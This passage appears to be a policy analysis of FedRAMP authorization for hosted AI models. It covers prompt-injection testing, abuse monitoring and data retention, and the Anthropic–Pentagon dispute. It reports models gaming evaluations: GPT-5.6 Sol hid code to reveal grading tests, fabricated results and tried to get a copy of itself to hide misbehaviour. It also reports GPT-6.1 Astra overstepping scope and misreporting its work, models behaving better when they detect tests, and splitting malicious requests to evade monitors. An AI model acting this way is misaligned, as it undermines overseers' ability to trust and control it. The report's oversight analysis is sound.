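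The opposing view is that a provider either meets a control or fails it, so an assessment cannot express a failure rate. This works for a firewall rule, which either blocks a connection or doesn't. A model that resists 99% of attacks has not met a requirement to resist attacks, but if assessors failed every such model, agencies would have none to use. If assessors passed them all, agencies couldn't tell from the result whether a model fails once in a hundred attempts or once in ten thousand.

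The rules are less rigid than this objection suggests. The control on assessments, CA-02, requires assessors to determine "the extent to which" controls work. FedRAMP also distinguishes between vulnerabilities that are "remediated" (gone), fully mitigated (the remaining risk is negligible), and partially mitigated. A provider could record its model's weakness to injection as partially mitigated and include the measured rate. If the provider did not intend to reduce the risk further, FedRAMP would call the weakness an "accepted vulnerability".

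FedRAMP has a precedent for reporting a rate. Its 2022 guidance required a phishing test of the provider's staff, in which the assessor sent deceptive emails and reported how many people clicked or gave up their passwords. FedRAMP did not expect every employee to resist every email. A prompt injection is much like a phishing email with a model as the target, and an assessor could similarly report how many injections succeeded.

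The existing controls are probably flexible enough to cover prompt injection, but they don't ensure that anyone tests for it or that two providers' results are comparable. To ensure both, FedRAMP would need to specify a test, a minimum number of attempts, and perhaps a threshold. NIST is working on controls for AI systems that may eventually fill part of this gap. Until then, an agency can ask whether the provider's last penetration test included hostile prompts, how many were tried and how many worked, whether the filters were on, and which model the assessor tested.

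## Safeguards against misuse

A person with a valid account could ask a hosted model for help with fraud, cyberattacks or unlawful surveillance. Cloud providers and model developers have several ways to stop this, but FedRAMP's controls require almost none of them. Some of these methods involve storing or reading customers' prompts, which makes the prompts less private.

### The layers

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and jailbreaks are attempts to get around that training. Refusals vary between developers and even between versions of one model family, according to AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a post for public-sector customers. When an agency switches to a newer model, that model may therefore refuse requests the old one accepted, or the reverse.

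Azure OpenAI's content filters sort harmful material into categories and assign it a severity level. Microsoft warns that the filters' quality may vary outside the main languages and tells customers to do their own testing.

Abuse monitoring examines a customer's behaviour over time. Microsoft's general system for Azure, as the company described it in 2025, scores how often a customer's text triggers the classifiers, how severe the material is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. Another AI model may then review some of the flagged text without storing it. If that review is inconclusive or unavailable, an authorized Microsoft employee may read the text on a secure workstation, with a manager's approval each time.

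Usage policies define what counts as misuse, and providers enforce them by suspending accounts. Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a similar process, in which AWS may suspend customers who break the terms or don't reply. An agency that doesn't check the email address on its AWS account could lose access to a case-search tool even if it hasn't broken the terms.

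### What each cloud does

In Azure Government, Microsoft leaves much of the monitoring to the customer. In a June 2026 copy of its current guide, Microsoft repeats its 2025 position that "not all features" of abuse monitoring are on and that customers are responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit misuse. Content filters are on by default, and customers can apply to modify them.

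Microsoft does not specify there which monitoring features are off. Storage and human review are the most likely, because Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that no Azure OpenAI feature then enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. Classifiers and automated review could still run without storage. Azure OpenAI holds FedRAMP High in both commercial Azure and Azure Government, so an agency cannot tell from the authorization level how closely Microsoft monitors for misuse.

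In early June 2026, the Bedrock manual's page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still described a fully automated process that stored no prompts and gave no person access to them. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, and AWS announced that Anthropic required human review and 30 days of storage for it, to find patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. Customers who opted in let their data leave AWS's security boundary, which removed the separation from Anthropic that Bedrock's deployment accounts provide. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all access to the model three days after it became available, citing a US export-control directive.

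AWS now stores the text and carries out any human review itself, without sharing the text with the developer. How much it stores depends on the model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that its classifiers have flagged. It stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8 and lists no such storage for the open-weight GPT-OSS models. Whatever the model, AWS may store, review and report apparent child sexual abuse material in images.

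These rules seem to apply in GovCloud too. AWS's published list of differences for Bedrock in GovCloud covers model availability and certification, but not abuse detection or storage. When Fable 5.1 reached GovCloud on 1 September, AWS (2026) said that Anthropic's extra policies on retention, safety review and access apply "wherever they're offered". AWS did not claim FedRAMP approval for the model in that announcement.

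Google Cloud's main documentation on abuse monitoring, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, contains no separate policy for Gemini for Government. The product runs on Google's general AI platform, so the platform's rules probably apply. For ordinary Gemini models, Google may log flagged prompts for up to 90 days and have employees assess them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, so an agency would have to check its contract to know whether it is exempt.

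Google monitors use of some other companies' models more closely, logging every prompt and response for Claude Fable and for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. To use Fable 5, customers must also let Google share this data with Anthropic. Bedrock no longer requires its customers to agree to similar sharing.

| Service and model | What the provider may store to detect misuse | Human review | How a customer can reduce it |
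|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, commercial | flagged text, if it needs human review | Microsoft staff, in some cases | apply for modified monitoring |
| Azure OpenAI, Azure Government | probably nothing, as of 2025 | probably none | already reduced |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | nothing | none | not needed |
| Bedrock, OpenAI models except GPT-OSS | flagged traffic, up to 30 days | none listed | ask for zero retention, if eligible |
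| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5.1 | all traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | get approval for zero retention |
| Google, ordinary Gemini | flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | buy under a Master Agreement |
| Google, Claude Fable and GPT Sol | all traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff | get the developer's approval, where offered |

Monitoring of the same OpenAI model can differ greatly between cloud providers. Microsoft offers GPT-5.6 Sol in Azure Government with some of its monitoring turned off, while Google logs everything customers send to Sol on its platform.

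Compliance rules can also remove a filter. Google's deployment guide lists Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, as authorized at FedRAMP High. At the Defense Department's Impact Level 4, it is still at the assessor stage, and Google Cloud gives instructions for turning it off. A defence office that follows them will run Gemini without this safeguard. Even at High, the authorization concerns the security of Model Armor as a service, so an agency would have to test for itself how much harmful text it catches.

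### Confidentiality against detection

Storing no prompts and letting nobody read them is the best way to keep them confidential, but it leaves the provider little evidence to examine when misuse becomes apparent only over many requests.

Suppose the case-search tool sends 200 witness statements a day to Claude on Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that controls what Bedrock may keep. In "none" mode, Bedrock writes no prompts or responses to lasting storage. In "aws_review" mode, AWS may store prompts and responses and have its staff read them, if the model requires that. Opus 4.8 stores nothing in any mode. Fable 5.1 normally requires "aws_review", so Bedrock rejects requests to it in "none" mode unless the account has an exemption.

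If the agency chooses Fable 5.1 without an exemption, AWS could hold up to 6,000 witness statements at a time, a month's worth. An intruder who reached that storage could take them, and AWS staff might read some of them. One AWS page limits human review to flagged traffic, but another allows it for "any request", so the agency should ask which is correct. With an exemption, AWS would store none of the statements.

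Suppose a thief steals the tool's credentials. Over three weeks, the thief sends 60 requests, each for a harmless-looking part of a program that breaks into hospital networks. A filter that checks one request at a time may pass all 60. If AWS has stored the text, its automated tools can examine the requests together and may recognize the program. With zero retention, AWS might still count flagged requests, as it did under its earlier system, but if the classifiers flagged none, AWS would have nothing to examine.

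If AWS stores no text, it has almost no chance of seeing the pattern in the thief's 60 requests. Even with stored text, AWS could miss the pattern, because the requests would be mixed in with about 4,200 ordinary ones. A patient thief could also spread them over several months, so that AWS deleted the early ones before the late ones arrived.

FedRAMP assesses only the confidentiality side of this choice. If AWS stores the statements, an assessor has another data store to check for encryption and access. AWS would have to report a theft of the statements to FedRAMP, but perhaps not someone's use of stolen credentials to attack a hospital with the model. The baseline includes a system monitoring control, SI-04, which might flag the stolen credentials if they were used from an unusual network address. The baseline does not require the provider to examine what the thief asked the model to write.

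A provider can store prompts and still hold a FedRAMP High authorization. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that the Deep Research agent keeps prompts and session data for seven days, and Google lists an agent of that name as authorized at High. But storing prompts gives the provider more data to protect, and the provider gets no credit in the assessment for better misuse detection.

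A possible compromise is to let the customer hold the records. AWS and Anthropic are building a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers use their own storage and encryption keys while automated tools look for misuse. Until 31 December 2026, those customers get zero retention instead, so AWS has no stored text from them to search, even for Anthropic's most capable models in GovCloud. Google already stores the logs for one version of its Gemini 4 Argon model in the customer's environment.

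An agency can do something similar today by turning on Bedrock's invocation logs and searching them itself. This keeps the text away from the provider's reviewers, but the agency needs people who can recognize misuse. It also needs to stop its own administrators from deleting the logs, since one of them could be misusing the model.

### Whether government users need fewer safeguards

The argument for fewer safeguards is that they can block agencies' legitimate work. Police analysts read threats and descriptions of violence, and military planners ask about weapons. AWS acknowledges in its post for public-sector customers that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need", and gives law-enforcement analysts as an example of users whose requests may be refused. In the case-search tool, a filter could block a witness's account of an assault because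 it describes violence.

Government employees have also usually passed some form of vetting, and they answer to courts, inspectors general and Congress. A cloud company's reviewer has no obvious need to read a witness statement, and giving the reviewer access creates another way for it to leak. On this view, the agency, rather than the provider, should monitor the agency's staff.

Misuse is still possible when an agency vets its users, because the provider sees an account and someone else may be using it. A thief with stolen credentials looks like an authorized user, at least at first. An insider may have passed every check years before deciding to misuse the system. Azure Government and GovCloud also admit some private companies, so not all users of a government cloud are government employees.

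The providers' documentation includes no figures on misuse from government accounts, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. But the need to do legitimate work is a much stronger argument for weakening refusals and filters than for weakening monitoring. An analyst studying violence needs a model that will process text about it. Monitoring doesn't prevent that work unless the provider mistakes it for abuse.

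Some providers already combine fewer refusals with closer monitoring. The Argon version that Google logs is called "Cyber Permissive", which suggests that it accepts more requests about hacking. Google applies the same logging to recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when customers use them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In Azure Government, by contrast, an agency can have modified filters and some of Microsoft's monitoring turned off. That may be reasonable if the agency monitors its own users well, but FedRAMP's assessment of Azure doesn't check whether it does.

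### How usage policies bind agencies

An agency that uses a hosted model usually has to follow the policies of both the host and the model's developer. On Bedrock, the developers' terms may restrict law enforcement, surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing or automated decisions about people. Some restrictions are absolute, but the agency can ask the developer for an exception to others. AWS advises customers to check the terms before they build anything. The case-search tool might need this check even though its model has FedRAMP approval, because a FedRAMP assessor tests the service's security, not whether a policing tool complies with Anthropic's terms.

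On Google's platform, a user with the right permission can accept the extra terms for "Advanced AI" models once for a whole project, after confirming that they have authority to bind their organization. The platform's standard administrator role includes that permission. In federal agencies, contracting officers normally hold the authority to sign contracts, but an engineer with the administrator role could accept terms that the agency never meant to accept. Google explains how to restrict the permission.

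### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute over usage terms between Anthropic and the Defense Department became a legal fight about national security. It began with failed talks over a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic demanded assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

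The government presents the dispute as a matter of military control. After an early court victory in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if sensitive systems depend on them, MeriTalk reported. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made the same case on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers develop weapons, a product they cannot use for that work is a supply chain risk.

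Anthropic says the government punished it for disagreeing in public. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. Michael's list of restrictions is broader than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on. Both descriptions could be accurate if he was referring to Anthropic's general terms and the company was referring to its final position in the talks.

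Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because they ruled on different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allows the department to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

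On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. The majority also cited tasks that the model had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. It held that the law did not require the department to show malice, and found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

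The part about refusals matters most for misuse safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests in order to prevent harm, but a military customer may see a refusal as the system failing when it is needed. This concern has some merit, because a commander has to know what a tool will do in an operation. But a customer can replace an unsuitable tool by buying another, and Lin reasons persuasively that the department went much further than that. The department also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

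Claude remained in FedRAMP-approved services after the designation. In May, two months later, AWS still listed it among its approved Bedrock models. An agency can therefore find Claude on an approved list while the Defense Department is excluding its developer as a security risk.

As of 20 November 2026, the Washington ruling stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because in three major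 cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Until then, contractors face the most immediate difficulty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that those whose contracts contain certain supply-chain clauses may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Defense Department tells them to. A company that builds the case-search tool for a civilian agency and also works for the Defense Department might have to keep Claude out of its defence work while continuing to use it for the civilian agency.

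## Accuracy, behaviour and alignment

Most agency staff will use a model for ordinary work, such as summarizing a statement or fixing code. They need it to produce correct results and stay within the task. Staying within the task is part of alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. Developers publish considerable evidence on accuracy and alignment, mostly in system cards. The FedRAMP process does not produce or require this evidence.

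### What evidence about behaviour looks like

Testers measure a model's behaviour by giving it many tasks, comparing each result with a standard, and reporting how often the model fell short. They measure factual error by checking the claims in a large set of answers. To test for bias, they change one detail of a prompt, such as the user's name, and compare the answers. In a test for deception, the model typically has something to gain by hiding what it did. To test for unauthorized action, testers give the model a task and enough access to exceed it, then inspect what it changed.

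These tests usually produce a rate, which holds for one version of a model under particular instructions. Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures, and developers often leave that to another AI model because there are too many answers for people to read.

A control assessment does not produce such rates, because it examines the system around the model. A system can pass every control without anyone checking the model's answers against the facts, as with the false summary in the case-search tool.

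### GPT-5.4

AWS announced FedRAMP High approval for GPT-5.4 in GovCloud in June 2026, almost four months after OpenAI released its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The card has no section on factual error, although the GPT-5.2 card has one. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for mistakes.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes a statement from OpenAI that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures are relative. If GPT-5.2 made a mistake in 50% of its responses, GPT-5.4 would make one in 41%, and if GPT-5.2 made one in 10%, GPT-5.4 would make one in about 8%. OpenAI tested on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. Choosing cases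 where an older model failed can exaggerate its successor's improvement, depending on how OpenAI ran the comparison.

The system card covers accuracy in one field, health. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 63.3%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was more precise when it had enough context but worse at asking for information that might be missing. If this weakness carries over to other work, the model might summarize a witness statement without mentioning that a page is missing.

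To test for bias, OpenAI used more than 600 prompts from imaginary users with typically male or female names, and had an older model, GPT-4o, rate the answers for harmful stereotypes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.0088, slightly better than GPT-5.2's 0.00997. OpenAI divided the measured results by ten to get these scores, because it chose prompts it considered about ten times harder than normal ones. The test compares only male and female names, and an agency working with case files would probably care at least as much about ethnicity.

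OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.4 accidentally destroys data. In the hardest version of the test, a coding agent works for a long time in files that the user is also changing, then has to undo its own changes without affecting the user's. The table compares GPT-5.4 with two earlier OpenAI coding models. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| What the test measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
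|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| leaving the user's work intact after a long task | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| undoing its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than its predecessors on the long tasks, but a score of 0.53 presumably means that the user's work survived only about half the time. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the model should do better in normal use. GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse at preserving the user's work, so a buyer who saw only one test of this risk could easily have misjudged it.

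The card has no section on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in ways its designers did not intend. It includes tests for strategic deception, run by an outside evaluator, Apollo Research. Apollo measured how often a near-final version of the model misrepresented or concealed something users or developers would consider important. According to OpenAI, Apollo found this in about 1% of cases when it did not nudge the model towards deception. Apollo saw no attempts by the model to disable oversight or copy itself out of its environment.

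Apollo also reported "evaluation awareness" at a rate of 21.3%, higher than in earlier models. The model's written reasoning often identified a scenario as a test. This makes the low deception rate less reassuring, because the model might behave differently in real work. Security assessors rarely have this problem, since a firewall applies the same rules to an assessor's traffic as to an attacker's.

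OpenAI revised part of the GPT-5.4 card on 24 April. In the March version, it reported that a monitor reading the model's reasoning could detect misbehaviour almost perfectly in one group of tests, a substantial improvement on GPT-5. In the revised version, it reported a substantial decline for the same group. OpenAI thinks much of the decline comes from flaws in the testing, and it will leave two of the tests out of future cards until it has improved them. An agency that read only the March version would have the wrong result.

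### Claude Sonnet 4.5

AWS made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 available in GovCloud in November 2025 (AWS, 2025) and listed it in its May 2026 table of approved Bedrock models. An agency that needs Class D should check that the approval covers GovCloud.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model is organized differently from OpenAI's, with separate chapters on honesty and reward hacking. The honesty tests use obscure questions and questions built on a false premise. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran some of the alignment tests. Anthropic concluded that the model had a "substantially improved safety profile" compared with earlier Claude models.

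Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.15% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the difference was within the margin of error. A low rate helps government users such as police analysts, but Anthropic ran this test only in English and without its safety classifiers, and it warns that refusal rates may differ in production.

The model also recognized many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes the system card's statement that the model "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Its better results might therefore partly reflect a better ability to spot tests. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi argues that this is not the main explanation, because the model also improved in tests that it could not have told apart from real use. The argument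 is good, though he accepts that awareness had some effect in many places.

The two cards are hard to compare because Anthropic's has separate chapters on honesty and reward hacking, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 has neither. An agency choosing between the two models on Bedrock would have to run its own tests to learn which one makes fewer mistakes.

### Whether a FedRAMP package would include any of this

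FedRAMP would require almost none of these results in the package for Bedrock, because none of its requirements concern factual error, bias or reward hacking. AWS could choose to include them under SA-11, the control on developer testing, with very little effort, since the system cards are already public.

A model's behaviour could enter the package indirectly if it revealed a security flaw. Suppose an agent in an AWS service finds a way to read another customer's files. AWS would have to record the vulnerability the agent used and reduce the risk. But the record could describe only that vulnerability, and AWS would not have to report that this model looks for vulnerabilities more often than other models do.

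If an agent deletes a file that its user had permission to delete, it hasn't exploited a vulnerability, and the deletion may not count as an incident.

### Differences between one developer's models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that an agency would be mistaken to rely on a developer's reputation instead of checking each model, because models from the same company can differ a great deal.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 also hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6 and was less inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, but it was slightly more likely to discourage or lecture them. In its reasoning, it mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Agencies can use Sonnet 5 in GovCloud, but the announcement of its availability there did not claim FedRAMP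 approval.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's behaviour can affect even a measurement of its ability. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested Sol on its software tasks in June. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model would probably complete half the time.

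Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

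| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating was counted strictly and far beyond the range METR can measure when it was counted generously, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An agency that picked Sol for its benchmark scores would need to know how the testers treated cheating.

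In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI also told METR about incidents that included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed these problems and shared them. If later models showed far fewer, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

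METR's result warrants caution for two reasons. The wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate in an agency's own work could be quite different. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

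Eligible agencies can use Sol in Azure Government, though its FedRAMP status there is unclear.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withheld it because of its behaviour in internal tests. Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

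Jain said that Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be related, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going past a limit its user set, but OpenAI has not said that they are.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so agencies could not use it in any government cloud. If OpenAI had released it, Microsoft could probably have added it to Azure OpenAI as an adaptive change, and FedRAMP's rules would not have required anyone to run or disclose the tests that stopped the release.

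### Agents with valid permissions

False answers do limited harm if a person checks them before acting on them. An agent uses tools and acts on its own, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

AWS announced FedRAMP High authorization for its coding agent, Kiro, in June 2026. In GovCloud's western region, Kiro can run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. AWS promoted GPT-5.4 in Kiro for its ability to use tools, operate software and check its own output over several steps. After an update, developers can pick a newly added model from a menu, with "no changes to existing workflows or access controls required". This is convenient, but it also gives a model that behaves differently the permissions that the agency set up for the old one.

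Suppose a developer asks an agent of this kind to remove old test files from the case-search tool's code, and the agent also deletes a colleague's unfinished work. The developer signed in properly, so IA-02 worked. AC-03 allowed the deletion because the developer's account has permission to delete both sets of files, and AU-12 recorded it correctly. All three controls worked as intended, but they did not prevent the loss. There is no public report of Kiro doing this, but it is close to what OpenAI measured when GPT-5.4 scored 0.53.

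People make this mistake too, and the controls never prevented it. But an agency usually gives staff access assuming they will ask before doing something drastic. Whether an agent asks depends partly on the model and partly on its instructions. OpenAI tested how reliably GPT-5.4 asks for confirmation when it operates a computer, and the model scored 1.00 for financial transactions and important messages and 0.94 in general. However, OpenAI lets application developers set their own confirmation policy, so the same model could ask before deleting a file in one agency's tool and not in another's.

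Some security controls limit the damage. Under least privilege (AC-06), an agency could let the agent change only a copy of the code, which a person then reviews. Logs help with the kind of fault that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra because they record what an agent did even if its own account is wrong, though someone still has to compare the logs with that account.

Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful. When AWS brought Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GovCloud, it suggested using the model for "autonomously patching vulnerabilities". An agent that installs its own fixes needs permission to change live systems, and what happens to those systems then depends on the agent's judgment.

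### Whether FedRAMP should assess behaviour

The best reason for leaving behaviour out is that its importance depends on the use. A model that gets one fact in a hundred wrong may be fine for drafting a newsletter but unacceptable for summarizing witness statements. FedRAMP assesses a service once for the whole government, without knowing how each agency will use it. The agency knows its own use and already has to decide whether to accept the risk when it issues its ATO.

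Security assessors also lack the methods to evaluate models' capabilities and behaviour. For one time-horizon measurement, METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, then searches the results for reward hacks and has several people review the suspicious ones. This normally takes at least one to two weeks, and for Sol it still produced no reliable figure. Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness to see how its behaviour changed. A firm that specializes in firewalls and access rules could not easily check that work, let alone repeat it for every model on Bedrock.

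A fixed pass mark would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near perfect on the company's simpler tests of harmful and harmless requests, so those tests no longer separated good models from better ones. For the same reason, OpenAI has replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one and introduced harder tests of prohibited content. If FedRAMP had written one of the old tests into its baseline, nearly every new model would now pass it, and providers could advertise the result.

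These arguments work well against a pass mark, but the argument from use has a limit, because some faults are bad in almost any job, such as giving a false account of completed work or deleting files the user wanted to keep. If every agency has to test for those faults separately, they will repeat the same work, which the government created FedRAMP to avoid. There is a strong case for running such tests once and sharing the results, though another body might be better placed than FedRAMP to run them.

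The main objection to leaving behaviour out is that agencies may take the label as a general endorsement. FedRAMP has complained that many people mistook an authorization for a government-wide acceptance of risk, so people do misread the label. But that mistake is about who accepts the risk, not whether a model's output is true.

Marketing makes it easier to read the authorizations too broadly. In its June newsletter, AWS called Kiro an "authorized agentic engineering partner for sensitive workloads" and named authorized infrastructure and model performance together as reasons for customers to "build with confidence", although the authorization belongs to the infrastructure. Press coverage has sometimes been more precise. When AWS announced the first approvals for Claude and Llama, FedScoop described where the models may run, reporting that agencies could now use them in high-sensitivity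 computing environments.

There is little direct evidence that agencies skip their own tests of a model because of the label, and neither FedRAMP's complaint nor the companies' announcements document a case. The risk is still plausible because ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to study a security package, and those agencies probably lack the staff to test a model too.

On balance, FedRAMP is right not to set a pass mark for behaviour, but it could do much more to prevent the misreading. It could state beside each AI service in its public listing that it has not assessed the models' accuracy or alignment. It could also require providers to name every model version in the package and link to its system card. Links alone would give agencies uneven evidence, since OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 has no section on factual error. FedRAMP could name a few subjects that the provider must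 address for each model, such as factual error, reward hacking and destructive actions, even if only to say that nobody has tested them. Each agency would still decide what rate of these failures it can accept.

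## Who assesses what FedRAMP leaves out

Some federal rules require tests of a model's output, at least where it affects people's rights or safety. The agency that uses the model is responsible for most of this testing. OMB and GSA write the main rules, and NIST contributes guidance and some testing, but none of them certifies a model's behaviour in a form that agencies could reuse as they do a FedRAMP assessment.

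### The agency's authorization to operate

An agency's own ATO could cover any of the missing subjects, but it doesn't have to. FedRAMP's (2026) final rules for agencies require an ATO for every federal information system that uses a certified cloud service. The official who signs it accepts risk to individuals as well as to the agency, and so could reasonably ask how often the model gets facts wrong, but the rules don't require the official to ask.

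These rules do not require the agency to publish its ATO letter. If the official refuses to sign the letter, the agency cannot put the system into use. An official who has signed can withdraw the ATO later.

Agencies must read the provider's secure configuration guide and apply the relevant settings. A May 2026 draft (FedRAMP, 2026) would also have required them to read every report on a service's continuing certification, to see whether changes had affected the risk they accepted. The final rules only recommend this, so an agency with few security staff may well skip the reports.

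### Testing high-impact uses

The strongest testing requirement is in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It applies only to "high-impact" uses of AI, so one office may have to test a model that another office can use untested. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to public services. A use can still be high-impact if a person oversees the decision.

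OMB lists purposes, such as diagnosing patients or identifying criminal suspects, that it presumes to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. Summarizing witness statements is not on the list, but the case-search tool would serve a listed purpose if the agency started using it to pick out suspects.

Before deploying a high-impact use, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real outcomes and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the use's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, costs, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on development must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk, separately from the ATO. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train and oversee the people who use the tool, and take feedback. It must also offer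 affected people a human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.

An agency usually cannot inspect a hosted model's code or training data. When it can't, OMB still requires it to test the model by other means, such as sending questions to the service and checking the answers. But OMB sets no pass mark and no minimum number of questions, so an agency could report that it had tested the model whether it tried 20 questions or 20,000.

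If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. There are two exceptions:

- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.
- A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

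Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and an annual inventory of their AI uses, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish the test results.

The memorandum also requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier tests misleading. A model replacement that FedRAMP treats as adaptive could easily meet that definition. The agency would then have to retest a model that its staff might have used for two weeks before the provider's notice arrived.

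### Tests and terms when buying AI

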